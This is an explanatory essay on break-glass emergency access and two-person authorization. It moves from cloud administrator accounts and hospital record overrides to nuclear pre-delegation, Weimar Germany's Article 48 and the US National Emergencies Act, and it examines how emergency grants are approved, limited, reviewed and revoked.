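# Break-glass access and dual authorization: granting emergency permissions and taking them back

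## What an emergency grant of permission has to achieve

Break-glass access is a prepared way to bypass a system's normal access limits in an emergency, designed so that other people notice its use and review it afterwards. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass, which anyone can reach, but only by visibly breaking the glass. Many such arrangements add dual authorization, or the two-person rule, under which an act goes ahead only if two separate parties approve or perform it. IT departments, hospitals, armies and governments use these arrangements for some powers that are dangerous in ordinary times but that they expect to need in an emergency.

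Suppose a company rents its email, files and sign-in service from Microsoft, and its administrators sign in with a password and a text message. The mobile network goes down and no messages arrive, so none of the administrators can sign in to fix anything or to let anyone else in. One of them opens a fireproof safe, takes out a hardware key that belongs to no particular employee, and signs in to an account reserved for emergencies. The sign-in sets off an alert to the other administrators. Once the network is back, colleagues check the logs to establish whether the emergency was real and whether the person with the key did anything beyond what the emergency required. This procedure follows Microsoft's guidance on emergency access accounts, which lists a mobile-network failure among the reasons for having them.

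Emergency access has to work without relying on whatever has failed. On 29 October 2025, a mistaken configuration change in Microsoft's own network disrupted its cloud services, including the sign-in service Entra, for more than eight hours, according to Petri's *Microsoft Azure Outage Hits Microsoft 365, Outlook, and Teams Users Globally*. Users could not log in to the web portals that administrators use to run their systems, and Microsoft told administrators to try command-line tools instead, according to Windows Report's *Massive Microsoft DNS Outage Disrupts Azure and Microsoft 365 Services*. An emergency account that depended on those portals would have been unusable, like the ordinary ones.

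### Permission and ability

Permission is what a system's rules and enforcement allow an actor to do, while ability is what the actor can in fact do, whether or not it is permitted. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) reported that in test after test on large shared computers, users managed to write programs that obtained information the system was meant to deny them. An actor can also have permission without ability. For example, a new employee with an administrator's account may have permission to rebuild the company's servers without knowing how.

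Some permissions let their holder change who has access to what. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that finding out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a certain file means checking whether he may read it, then whether he may change the list of people who may read it, then whether he may change who controls that list, and so on. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) raises a related worry about AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on other software). An agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve somebody else's access, and a review that takes permissions one at a time can miss this. In an emergency grant, the permission to watch most closely is the one that lets its holder change the terms of the grant.

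Standing privilege is permission that someone holds all the time, even when not using it. Revocation withdraws a permission but does not undo what the holder did with it. Revoking a permission while someone is using it can also cause problems. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an owner who revokes a user's access to a file while the user has it open. They note that letting the user finish may expose data the owner has just realized is sensitive, while cutting him off at once may badly disrupt his work. That disruption is more dangerous in an emergency, because the interrupted work may be the repair.

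Break-glass access does not always remove standing privilege. Microsoft recommends that the emergency account hold its powerful role permanently, whereas ordinary administrators may have to activate theirs for each use. Access is instead restricted by keeping the emergency account's sign-in credentials in a safe, so the protection depends on how secure the safe is and how reliably an alert reports the account's use.

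### Least privilege and separation of privilege

Two design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper explain why emergency grants exist and why so many involve a second person.

Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." The main reason for the rule is to limit the damage an account can do through accident or error. It also helps after an incident, because if few programs hold a given privilege, investigators who suspect misuse have few programs to examine. The military's need-to-know rule is the same idea applied to secrets. But least privilege is based on ordinary work, so an organization that follows it strictly will find in an emergency that nobody at hand has the permissions needed to respond. Break-glass access is the usual solution. It lets the organization keep everyday permissions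 tight and still grant extra ones in an emergency.

Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock needing two keys is more secure than a lock needing one. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the observation to Roger Needham. Once the mechanism is locked, its owner can separate the keys and make different people, organizations or programs responsible for them, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their two examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and military systems that launch a nuclear weapon only if two people independently give the correct command.

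The protection a second key gives depends on how independent its holder is, so the two examples guard against different things. At the bank, the customer holds one key and the bank holds the other, and neither works for the other. The two officers in a missile crew have the same employer, training and orders. Requiring a command from each is valuable because it stops one officer from acting alone, but a convincing false order would reach both of them.

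Requiring a second key also makes somebody pause. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary uses the now largely forgotten term "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access, so that someone can judge whether they need it.

Break-glass designs also rely on "compromise recording", an idea from the same paper that its two writers trusted less. It means accepting that someone may get in and making sure that the owner finds out. In their example, a thief can steal papers from a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, but only by wrecking the cabinet. They thought that this worked poorly in computers, where a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever intruder can erase the record of it. An emergency account has the same weakness if it can delete its own logs.

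### Two ways to fail

An emergency grant fails if people lack the permission when they need it, or if someone uses it when they should not. Most safeguards against one failure make the other more likely.

Ordinary security design treats wrongly refusing access as a milder error than wrongly granting it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend fail-safe defaults, meaning that the system refuses access unless a rule explicitly allows it. A mistake in such a system tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which is soon fixed because the person refused complains. A mistake in a system that allows access by default tends to let the wrong person in, and nobody complains about that. This reasoning is sound for a permission that people use every morning. It is much weaker for one that they use once in five years, because nobody complains until a crisis, when the refusal itself does harm. Microsoft's *Plan and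 implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that a company that never tests its emergency accounts may discover during an incident that the credentials have expired or that someone has disabled the accounts.

An approval rule can cause a lockout. Microsoft describes a configuration in which every top administrator has to activate the role before using it, activation requires approval, and the organization has named no approvers. The system then treats any active top administrators as the default approvers, but none are active because each is waiting for approval, so the organization can no longer administer its own systems.

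Requiring a second approver makes misuse less likely but makes genuine requests more likely to fail. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that any one approver fails to answer an urgent request in time in 5% of cases and is fooled by an impostor in 1% of cases. If two must approve and their lapses are independent, an impostor's chance of success falls from 1% to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, while the chance that a genuine request fails rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The first risk falls by 0.99 percentage points and the second rises by 4.75. On these numbers, the second approver is worth having only if a year's attempts at misuse, had they all succeeded, would do nearly five times as much harm as leaving all of a year's emergencies unmet (4.75 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 4.8).

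The figures are invented and real ones are hard to find, but the general result does not depend on them. A second approval is probably not worth the delay on a hospital ward where a nurse needs a patient's allergy record within the minute, but it probably is for a bank moving its reserves. The result also assumes that the two approvers make mistakes independently. If the same forged email would fool both, the second signature adds almost no protection.

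Nuclear planners faced these two errors in their most extreme form. After the Second World War, US policymakers wanted weapons that would always work when a president called on them and would never go off through accident, faulty equipment, human error or malice, according to *Always/Never*, Sandia National Laboratories' description of its own documentary. Sandia is one of the laboratories that engineer the weapons. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* credits the scholar Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never" dilemma. For a time, there were very few safeguards for the "never" half. In late 1960, a senior staff member at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory advised a US soldier in West Germany to shoot at the nuclear bombs aboard German fighter-bombers if he became worried that someone might misuse them, according to the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs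 Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (2014).

The remedy for the "always" half conflicts directly with the other half. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances if there was no time for him, or whoever was acting in his place, to decide. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), call this pre-delegation and reason that a lock needing a code from Washington would defeat it, because the order exists for the case in which Washington does not respond or has been destroyed. The commander must therefore already have everything that a legitimate launch order requires. But he can then also make an illegitimate order look legitimate to everyone below him, so the arrangement is safe only as long as he is honest.

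Feaver and Geers add a third requirement to the original two: elected civilians must stay in charge of the weapons. Pre-delegation strains this requirement too, even if no commander abuses the authority, because in a crisis the real decisions pass very quickly to the military. Outside the nuclear case, too, an emergency grant can be available when people need it and go unabused, yet still leave someone different in control at the end.

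### The decisions a designer has to make

Anyone who designs an emergency grant has seven things to settle, roughly in this order.

1. Who declares the emergency? The person nearest the trouble usually sees it first, and may also have the most to gain from calling it an emergency.
2. Who approves the grant? Approvers need enough independence to refuse, enough knowledge to judge the request, and a way for others to reach them at three in the morning.
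3. Who holds the key? Approval is a decision, while the key is the means of acting on it. Someone who holds a whole key can skip the decision, which is why some designs divide it.
4. How wide is the grant? Designers can fix an envelope, an outer limit on what anyone may receive in an emergency. Feaver and Geers found the balance hard to strike for nuclear orders: it is difficult to write good instructions for a crisis that one can barely imagine, and dangerous to leave a commander much room to interpret them.
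5. When does it end? A lease is a permission that runs out at a set time unless someone renews it. Other grants last until somebody takes them back. Pre-delegated nuclear authority should in theory return to the president as soon as communications do, but Feaver and Geers expected that to be difficult in a fast-moving crisis.
6. What keeps approval real? Rubber-stamping, or approving requests without a review that could have stopped a bad one, leaves the procedure looking intact on paper.
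7. What does someone have to undo afterwards? Closing the account leaves in place whatever its user changed, copied or created while it was open.

The scope of a grant, its duration and the number of approvers affect one another. Narrow grants with short leases produce more requests, and an approver who sees the same request many times a day is likely to stop reading it, so such grants may be less cautious than they look. A designer who adds approvers to make misuse harder may have to make the grant broader or longer, because reassembling them takes too long.

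The same decisions arise when the recipient is a defender AI, an AI system that people use to detect, stop or repair attacks, including attacks by other AI systems. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put least privilege first among ten principles for managing AI agents. They also want defence to move ahead of offence in computer security. These aims can conflict, because attackers may be free of the rules that bind a defender AI, and its operators may then want to loosen its limits for a time. Feaver and Geers, writing about human commanders, noted that a cyber attack has often done its damage before anyone can weigh the evidence, and they thought some automated response was inevitable. They also thought system administrators could stop most attacks with the authority they already had. For the remaining attacks, the operators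 of a defender AI would have to decide how much extra authority to grant it and how to make sure they can revoke that authority, since the system may act faster than they can follow.

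## Setting up and using a break-glass account

Microsoft publishes instructions for emergency administrator accounts in its cloud services, as does the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that sets computer-security rules for the Australian government. Together, the instructions cover these accounts from creation to the review after someone has used one. Hospitals give similar emergency access to thousands of clinicians, and their records show what happens when people use it every day.

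### Creating, storing and testing the account

The organization starts by creating at least two accounts, so that losing one key does not lock it out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Break glass account setup* gives a model configuration with two accounts, Break Glass 1 and Break Glass 2. Both have the Global Administrator role, which has the widest powers in Microsoft's sign-in service.

Both accounts have to work without the normal sign-in system. Many companies check employees' identities on their own server before letting them into Microsoft's cloud, so if that server goes down, employees can't get into the cloud. Microsoft therefore recommends emergency accounts that exist only in the cloud, with separate emergency access for the company's own machines. The accounts should also use a different sign-in method from the everyday one. If administrators normally confirm their identity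 with a phone app, the emergency accounts should use a hardware key. Neither account should rely on an employee's phone, since employees lose phones and change jobs.

Automatic rules can also make the account unusable. Conditional Access, Microsoft's system for blocking sign-ins that do not meet set conditions, might require a company-approved laptop, and one badly written condition can shut out every administrator. Microsoft tells customers to exempt emergency accounts from any policy that could block them and from clean-up routines that remove unused accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system access* (2026) recommend disabling privileged access after 45 days of inactivity. Microsoft suggests testing emergency accounts at least every 90 days, so an organization that followed both without an exception could have its emergency account disabled halfway between tests.

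Microsoft recommends keeping the credentials in fireproof safes at separate locations, so that one fire or burglary cannot take them all, and changing a safe's combination whenever someone with access leaves. Microsoft's workshop guidance adds that access to the credentials should require more than one person, so that no administrator can secretly use them alone. Some organizations split the credential among several people for the same reason. The Australian Signals Directorate instead assigns each account a custodian, who alone should know its credentials. This makes it easier to hold someone accountable, but the custodian may be hard to reach when the account is needed, such as on a holiday weekend.

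Every sign-in should set off an alert. Microsoft's sample configuration sets the threshold at zero, so a single sign-in sends administrators an email, a text or a phone call. The workshop guidance also calls for alerts on password and role changes, which can expose an intruder who is preparing the account for later use. Like the account, the alerts need to be independent of systems that may fail in an emergency. A text will not arrive during a mobile-network failure, and an administrator who cannot sign in cannot read company email.

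After someone else has used the account, even for good reason, its custodian changes the credentials so that the user does not keep access. The custodian then tests the new credentials to make sure they work.

In the quarterly drill Microsoft recommends, staff sign in and perform an administrative task, because an account may still allow sign-in after losing the role it needs. They also check that the alert goes off and that the list of authorized people is current. If signing in depends on a particular device, they check that the device has two internet connections that would not fail together. Microsoft also recommends repeating the drill whenever IT staff leave or change jobs. The Australian Signals Directorate asks for less testing, only when an organization first sets up emergency access and after each fundamental change to its infrastructure or change of credentials.

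### What the account gives up

An account that works when other controls fail also lacks their protection. Conditional Access may stop a thief who tries an ordinary administrator's password from an unknown computer, but the organization has exempted the emergency account, so it won't stop a thief who has those credentials. That thief also gets the widest role immediately, without needing approval.

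Microsoft's workshop guidance still advises leaving at least one emergency account without multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), so that the account can be used if the authentication service fails. But a password alone no longer opens Microsoft's main administration portals. From 15 October 2024, Microsoft was due to start requiring a second proof from everyone who signs in to them, whatever their role (NVISO, 2024). Its main guidance now recommends a passkey (a cryptographic credential that can be stored on a hardware key) or a digital certificate, both of which meet the requirement and resist phishing.

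Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, reject permanently powerful emergency accounts. In their design, the account can only request temporary powers. Several people approve the request, and software withdraws the powers after a short, preset period. A thief could do much less with such an account, but it would be useless in a lockout where the approval system is down or no approver can sign in. The white paper promotes a data-access design from the company AlienGiraffe AI, and its evidence is weaker than it looks. Its main example is a break-in at Microsoft that, by the paper's own description, began with an old test account that had accumulated powers, not a break-glass account. An organization could reasonably use approved, temporary powers for most emergencies and keep a permanently powerful account in the safe for when approval is impossible.

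### Overriding access limits on patient records

A hospital cannot keep its emergency credentials in a safe, because staff on any ward may need them at any hour. Most electronic record systems instead let clinicians override access limits themselves, usually after giving a reason that someone may check later. The thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* argues for this approach because care is hard to predict and hard to fit to strict rules, and because in a crisis having the information matters more than keeping it private.

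Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system and found that staff overrode its access controls too often and too widely for the overrides to count as exceptions. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, reports that in a Norwegian study, probably this one, about 45% of users had authorized themselves to open patient records, and had opened about half of 100,000 records this way.

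Rostad and Edsberg judged that the log was too large, and the recorded reasons too often preset or uninformative, to audit for misuse. Their finding does not show that half the hospital's staff were looking at records improperly. Some staff had given informative reasons, which the researchers used to work out how the system could meet the same needs without an override.

Those logs are twenty years old, but newer research describes the same habit at hospital medicine cabinets, where a nurse can override the cabinet to take out a drug before a pharmacist checks the order. The review *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* reports frequent non-urgent overrides and links them to queues at the cabinet, late prescriptions and confusion about what the rules allowed. Stated reasons are no more reliable elsewhere. In two Saudi hospitals, staff selected no reason for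 37.7% of the drug alerts they overrode, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, propose limiting in advance which records an override opens. Their design is for hospitals where patients set their own rules about who may read their records. In an emergency, a clinician signs in, identifies the patient biometrically and attaches sensors that measure signs such as heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure. Software compares the readings with fixed criteria for emergency states, such as hypoxia (too little oxygen). A prepared table lists the relevant categories of record for each state, and the override opens every category listed for at least one detected state.

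An outside authority then checks the request and signs a token that specifies the clinician, the patient, the permitted categories of records and how long the token is valid. The record system releases only records in those categories and logs the token's use. The patient's restrictions do not affect the decision, so an old refusal cannot block urgent care.

Muslim and Grégoire tested the release step on synthetic records. With 500 records, the system withheld between 78% (for trauma) and 93% (for hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar). With 1,000 records, it withheld between 85.4% and 95.5%. They did not test whether a clinician could treat a patient safely with the records it released. The system also requires abnormal readings before it grants an override. A stable patient who is about to receive a drug he is allergic to has normal vital signs, so his nurse could not get an override until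 the reaction had started. Nobody can get a token while the outside authority is offline.

### Reviewing what people did

When the check before access is weak or absent, the organization has to rely on review afterwards. A reviewer needs to know who used the access, why, and what they did with it. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organizations to document all three, and warns that nobody can trace actions taken through a shared emergency account directly to an individual and that the system may not generate event logs at all. A handwritten register at the safe supplies some of the missing information. Microsoft also gives organizations the option of a separate emergency account for each administrator, which makes the record clearer but increases the number of powerful accounts to guard.

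The user also must not be able to alter or delete the log. The Australian Signals Directorate calls for central logging, but that helps only if the emergency account can't control the central log store. The safest arrangement is to copy each entry, as it occurs, to a system that different people run.

A company that uses break-glass access twice a year can examine both events line by line, but a hospital cannot examine every override that closely. If each check took ten minutes, examining one override for each of the roughly 50,000 records in the Norwegian figures would take more than 8,300 hours, or nearly five years of one person's work.

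Hospitals can check a sample instead. Suppose reviewers pick 2% of overrides at random and recognize misuse whenever they see it. An employee who snoops once has a 2% chance of being caught, while one who snoops 50 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Sampling deters habitual snooping much better than a single look at a neighbour's file. It also requires reviewers to tell misuse from care, which they couldn't do with the hospital logs because the recorded reasons were uninformative. Software could pick out suspicious events by comparing each employee with similar colleagues, one of the methods that *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* describes. But if half the ward's staff override the limits every day, the comparison will treat overriding as normal.

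Deterrence also depends on consequences. Fordham University's *Emergency Access via Privileged Access Management Policy* (2023) requires security staff and a technical team to review everything done during emergency access within 24 hours, and people who break the rules risk dismissal. Reviewing the activity this soon also helps because those involved still remember what they did.

### Signs that the arrangement is failing

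Routine use is the easiest sign to measure, because it only requires counting overrides per month. A high count often means that ordinary permissions are too narrow for people's work. Widening one of those permissions may protect privacy better than disciplining the staff who work around it.

Shared credentials are harder to spot. If people outside the list of authorized users know the password, the log cannot show who used the account. New Zealand's government security manual bans shared credentials for administrator accounts but exempts break-glass accounts, according to *NZISM 3.6 to 3.9*, a comparison of its editions. The exemption is reasonable only if organizations change the credentials after each use.

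A break-glass account is suspect if nobody can give the date of its last successful test. Even regular testing can miss the fact that nobody reads the alerts. Microsoft tells organizations to let monitoring staff know when a drill is under way, so the drill shows that the alert goes off but not that anyone would respond to it without warning. An occasional unannounced test would check this by measuring how long it takes someone to call about the alert.

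### Facebook's outage of October 2021

Drills can also leave out the failure that eventually happens. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, Facebook staff issued a command meant to assess spare capacity on the network linking the company's data centers. The command disconnected all the data centers. Software that should have blocked it had a bug, according to Facebook (2021). The company's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, then withdrew from the internet, as Facebook had designed them to do if they lost contact with the data centers. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for more than five hours, according to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* (2021).

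Facebook's recovery tools depended on the systems that had failed. Engineers could not reach the data centers over the usual network, and their out-of-band access, a separate connection for emergencies, was down too. Many of the internal tools for diagnosing an outage stopped working without the name servers. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed them down and the equipment was hard to modify even in person.

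Facebook had long run "storm" drills, deliberately taking a data center or a whole region offline. The drills helped with the restart, when switching everything on at once could have overloaded electrical systems and caused new crashes. But no drill had simulated the loss of the whole network, and getting in was slow. Facebook's account describes slower recovery from a rare failure as worth accepting for much better everyday security. That may be right for a social network, but a hospital might not accept a five-hour wait. Designers can look for the same weakness by listing everything the emergency route uses, including the badge reader on the door, and checking which items would still work if the main system were down.

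### One lockout from start to finish

The incident below is invented and combines the Microsoft, Australian and Fordham procedures. A company administrator tightens a Conditional Access policy and applies it to everyone by mistake.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 14:00 | The policy takes effect. Within minutes, no administrator can sign in. |
| 14:20 | Two administrators try their own accounts from different devices and fail. They phone the head of security, who agrees that this is an emergency and authorizes one task: switching off the policy. |
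| 14:45 | The account's custodian and one of the administrators open the safe. They write their names, the time and the reason in a paper register. |
| 15:00 | The administrator signs in at a secure workstation reserved for this purpose. The alert reaches the security team, and one of its members phones to confirm that the sign-in is the expected one. |
| 15:10 | She switches off the policy while the custodian writes down each change he sees. Other administrators can sign in again, and she signs out. |
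| 16:00 | The custodian registers a new hardware key, removes the old one from the account, tests the new one and locks it away. |
| Tuesday 11:00 | Reviewers who took no part compare the notes with the central log. They classify the use as a genuine emergency, but the log shows a change that is missing from the notes: the administrator also exempted her own everyday account from Conditional Access. She says she feared a second lockout. The reviewers remove the exemption, because the authorization did not cover it. |
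| Friday | The company decides to run new policies in report-only mode first, which shows whom a policy would block without blocking them. The head of security closes the review. |

The administrator may well have meant no harm, but her exemption would have outlasted both the old key and the emergency. The reviewers found the exemption only because they could compare a log she could not edit with a written authorization.

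## Deciding who may declare an emergency and who can end it

In the invented lockout, the administrators who needed the emergency account first had to persuade the head of security, who gained nothing from the emergency. But a president or prime minister who declares a national emergency usually gains powers by doing so. Constitutions commonly rely on a parliament or a court to object. In Germany in 1930, the parliament exercised its right to object, but the government went ahead anyway.

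### Article 48 and the vote of July 1930

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution gave the elected president emergency powers. If public safety and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, he could take any measures needed to restore them, with the army's help if necessary. He could also temporarily suspend seven basic rights: personal liberty, the privacy of the home, the secrecy of post and telephone, free expression, assembly, association and property.

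The Weimar constitution placed two checks on the president's emergency measures. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign each one, but the president appointed and dismissed chancellors, so the countersignature was hardly independent. The president also had to inform the Reichstag, the parliament, without delay and withdraw any measure at its demand. Article 48 promised a further law to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one, so nobody had fixed how far the measures could go. The first president, Friedrich Ebert, used them against economic trouble as well as armed uprisings.

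In March 1930, a coalition government collapsed in a dispute over raising unemployment insurance contributions by half a percentage point, according to the teaching materials *Die Endphase der Weimarer Republik*. President Paul von Hindenburg then appointed Heinrich Brüning chancellor, although Brüning had no majority. On 16 July, the Reichstag voted 256 to 193 against his bill to cover the budget deficit, and Hindenburg enacted a modified version by emergency decree. Two days later, the Reichstag voted 236 to 221 to annul the decree. Brüning had Hindenburg dissolve the Reichstag immediately and then reissued the measures in modified form, according to Weimarer Republik's *July 1930*.

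The new decree, dated 26 July, kept most of the annulled measures and also enacted the budget. Germany did not vote until 14 September, 58 days after the dissolution, and until then no sitting parliament could object. The election raised the Nazi party from 12 seats to 107. In the new Reichstag, Communist, Nazi and nationalist DNVP deputies moved to repeal the July decree, according to the index of parliamentary records in Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen*. Their parties together had 225 of 577 seats. The Social Democrats, who had led the July vote, could have given them a majority but now tolerated Brüning because they feared that his fall would help Hitler. He governed by decree until Hindenburg withdrew his support in May 1932.

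Emergency decrees gradually replaced ordinary lawmaking. By a common count, the Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and 5 in 1932, while the president issued 5, 44 and 66 emergency decrees. Historians' totals differ slightly, but all show the same trend.

The constitution let the president dissolve the Reichstag only once for the same reason, as Wikiwand's *Reichstag (Weimar Republic)* notes, but he chose the reason and could find a new one each time. In September 1932, Hindenburg's written reason was the danger that the Reichstag would demand the repeal of his latest decree. He was openly using his power to dissolve the Reichstag to block its check on his power to issue decrees.

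### The decree and the act of 1933

Hindenburg made Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. After a fire in the Reichstag building on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended all seven rights until further notice. Raithel (2000) points to its formal continuity with emergency decrees of September 1923 and July 1932, but the 1933 decree lasted until the end of Nazi rule. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, describes it as the start of a permanent state of emergency and the real constitution of the Third Reich.

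The government used the decree to arrest Communist deputies, among many others. The arrests removed some of the people who could have voted to repeal the decree and would have voted against Hitler's next proposal.

That proposal was the Enabling Act, which the Reichstag passed on 23 March by 444 votes to 94, with Nazi paramilitaries in the building. Only the Social Democrats voted against it. The translation in German History Sources' *Nazi Enabling Act* shows that the cabinet could now pass laws itself, even laws that departed from the constitution. The act protected the Reichsrat, the chamber representing the German states, as an institution, but the government abolished the chamber in February 1934.

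The Enabling Act also had an end date, 1 April 1937. By then the Nazis were the only legal party, and in January 1937 their Reichstag extended the act to 1941. In 1939 it extended the act again, to May 1943. That month Hitler extended the powers by decree, with no end date. The time limit had not restrained the government in those ten years, because Hitler had chosen everyone who voted on the renewals.

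### How far Article 48 was to blame

Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on Article 48. Karl Dietrich Bracher, in *Die Auflösung der Weimarer Republik* (1955), treated Brüning's government by decree as the first stage in the republic's dissolution. On this view, parties had less reason to compromise once a chancellor could govern without them. Werner Conze argued in the 1950s that the parties had already failed to govern, and that Brüning's decrees were an attempt to keep the state working.

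The earlier record supports neither view completely. Morsey counts 136 emergency decrees and six enabling acts between 1919 and 1923, and the republic survived those years. The historian Stibbe argues that centrist parties came to see temporary dictatorship, on terms set by parliament, as a way to protect democracy from military rule. They acted on this belief by passing two enabling acts in late 1923.

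The emergency powers granted by these acts also lapsed. The first act was to end by 31 March 1924, or earlier if the government or the parties in it changed. It ended within weeks, when the Social Democrats left the cabinet. The second ran out on 15 February 1924, and the government had to consult a committee of the Reichstag before issuing decrees under it. The ministers who held these powers depended on parties that could leave the coalition, and the Reichstag was still free to refuse another act.

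Even so, much of what they had done stayed in place. A decree of January 1924 abolished Germany's traditional jury trials, which never returned in their old form. When the Reichstag tried to change some of the decrees in March, Ebert dissolved it. The weakness that Brüning later used was already visible under Ebert, who wanted the republic to survive.

Article 48 probably played a limited part in the collapse of the Weimar Republic. Governments used it to stay in office without a majority for nearly three years, and it gave Hitler an existing legal procedure for suspending rights. It did not cause the Depression or win votes for the Nazis, and Hindenburg appointed Hitler under a different article.

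### The National Emergencies Act

US presidents get most of their emergency powers from individual laws that apply once the president declares an emergency. Before 1976, these declarations did not expire automatically. A Senate committee found in 1973 that four were still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933, and that they kept about 470 special powers available.

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop emergencies from continuing unnoticed. The president declares an emergency by proclamation and must name the laws whose powers he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before the anniversary, and he can end it at any time. Originally, Congress could also end it by a majority vote in both chambers, without his signature.

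The Supreme Court removed that last option in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case. One chamber of Congress had used a similar shortcut to overrule a decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal position only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. Congress amended the emergencies act in 1985 to comply with the ruling. To end an emergency against the president's wishes, Congress now needs two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. With every member voting, the number of votes needed rose from 218 to 290 in the House and from 51 to 67 in the Senate.

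In February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to get money for a wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Under the original rule, those votes would have ended the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to let the emergency end a month later.

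About 50 US national emergencies were in force in 2025. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government assets during the hostage crisis, and presidents had renewed it 46 times by the end of 2025. Most of the others also support economic sanctions, so an emergency's duration does not prove abuse. But the yearly renewal deadline puts little pressure on presidents to end an emergency, because they can renew it by publishing a notice.

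In 2025, Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to impose tariffs under the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The Court distinguished the president's power to "regulate" imports from the power to tax, which belongs to Congress, according to Paul, Weiss's *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*.

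The ruling limited what a president may do in an emergency without deciding whether these emergencies were real. By then, the government had already collected more than $130 billion under the tariffs, and it imposed replacements under another law within hours, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That law, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, allows such tariffs for only 150 days unless Congress extends them.

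The National Emergencies Act sets deadlines meant to force Congress to vote on any resolution to end an emergency. In March 2025, the House's Republican majority adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against the emergencies behind the tariffs on Canada and Mexico. The rule kept the deadline from arriving, so members of the president's party did not have to vote against him.

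### Emergencies and democratic decline

The German and American cases are too few to show whether emergency powers generally damage democracy. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, using expert ratings of each country's institutions, and found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The revised paper, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), puts the figure at 75%. The comparison controls for other influences such as economic development and inequality, according to Lührmann and Rooney's summary in Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019).

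A 75% increase in a small risk may still leave the risk small. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year (an invented figure), the chance under an emergency would be 3.5%, and most emergencies would still pass without a decline. The estimate also changed from 59% to 75% between editions of one paper, which is another reason not to rely on the exact number.

It is harder to establish whether emergencies cause democratic decline. A government that already intends to weaken its opponents may declare an emergency as a first step, or a violent political crisis may produce both the emergency and the decline. Lührmann and Rooney (2019) wrote that emergencies may be a symptom of a democracy in trouble as well as something that speeds its decline. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found that governments are more likely to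 declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis, which can itself strain a democracy. Terrorism may also damage democracy in other ways. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively puts more weight on the growth of the security state and on populist politics than on emergency powers.

Natural disasters offer a better test, because a government cannot cause one to gain power. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018 and found no link between natural disasters and democratic decline, but did find one between decline and emergencies that governments declared over domestic, man-made events. This suggests that extra powers alone rarely ruin a healthy democracy, and that the danger is greatest when the emergency concerns the government's own opponents. Peltz also found abuse less likely in countries with an independent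 high court and an opposition able to investigate, though these countries may be safer for other reasons.

Wider emergency powers do not clearly help governments handle disasters. Across 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, natural disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, after adjusting for the number of people affected. This may be because badly governed countries adopt such constitutions more often, but the result does not support the claim that broad powers save lives.

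Stricter rules don't guarantee compliance either. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 of them, about 13%, unlawful. Declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. A longer procedure gives a government more rules to break, and some governments may skip seeking approval when they expect to be refused.

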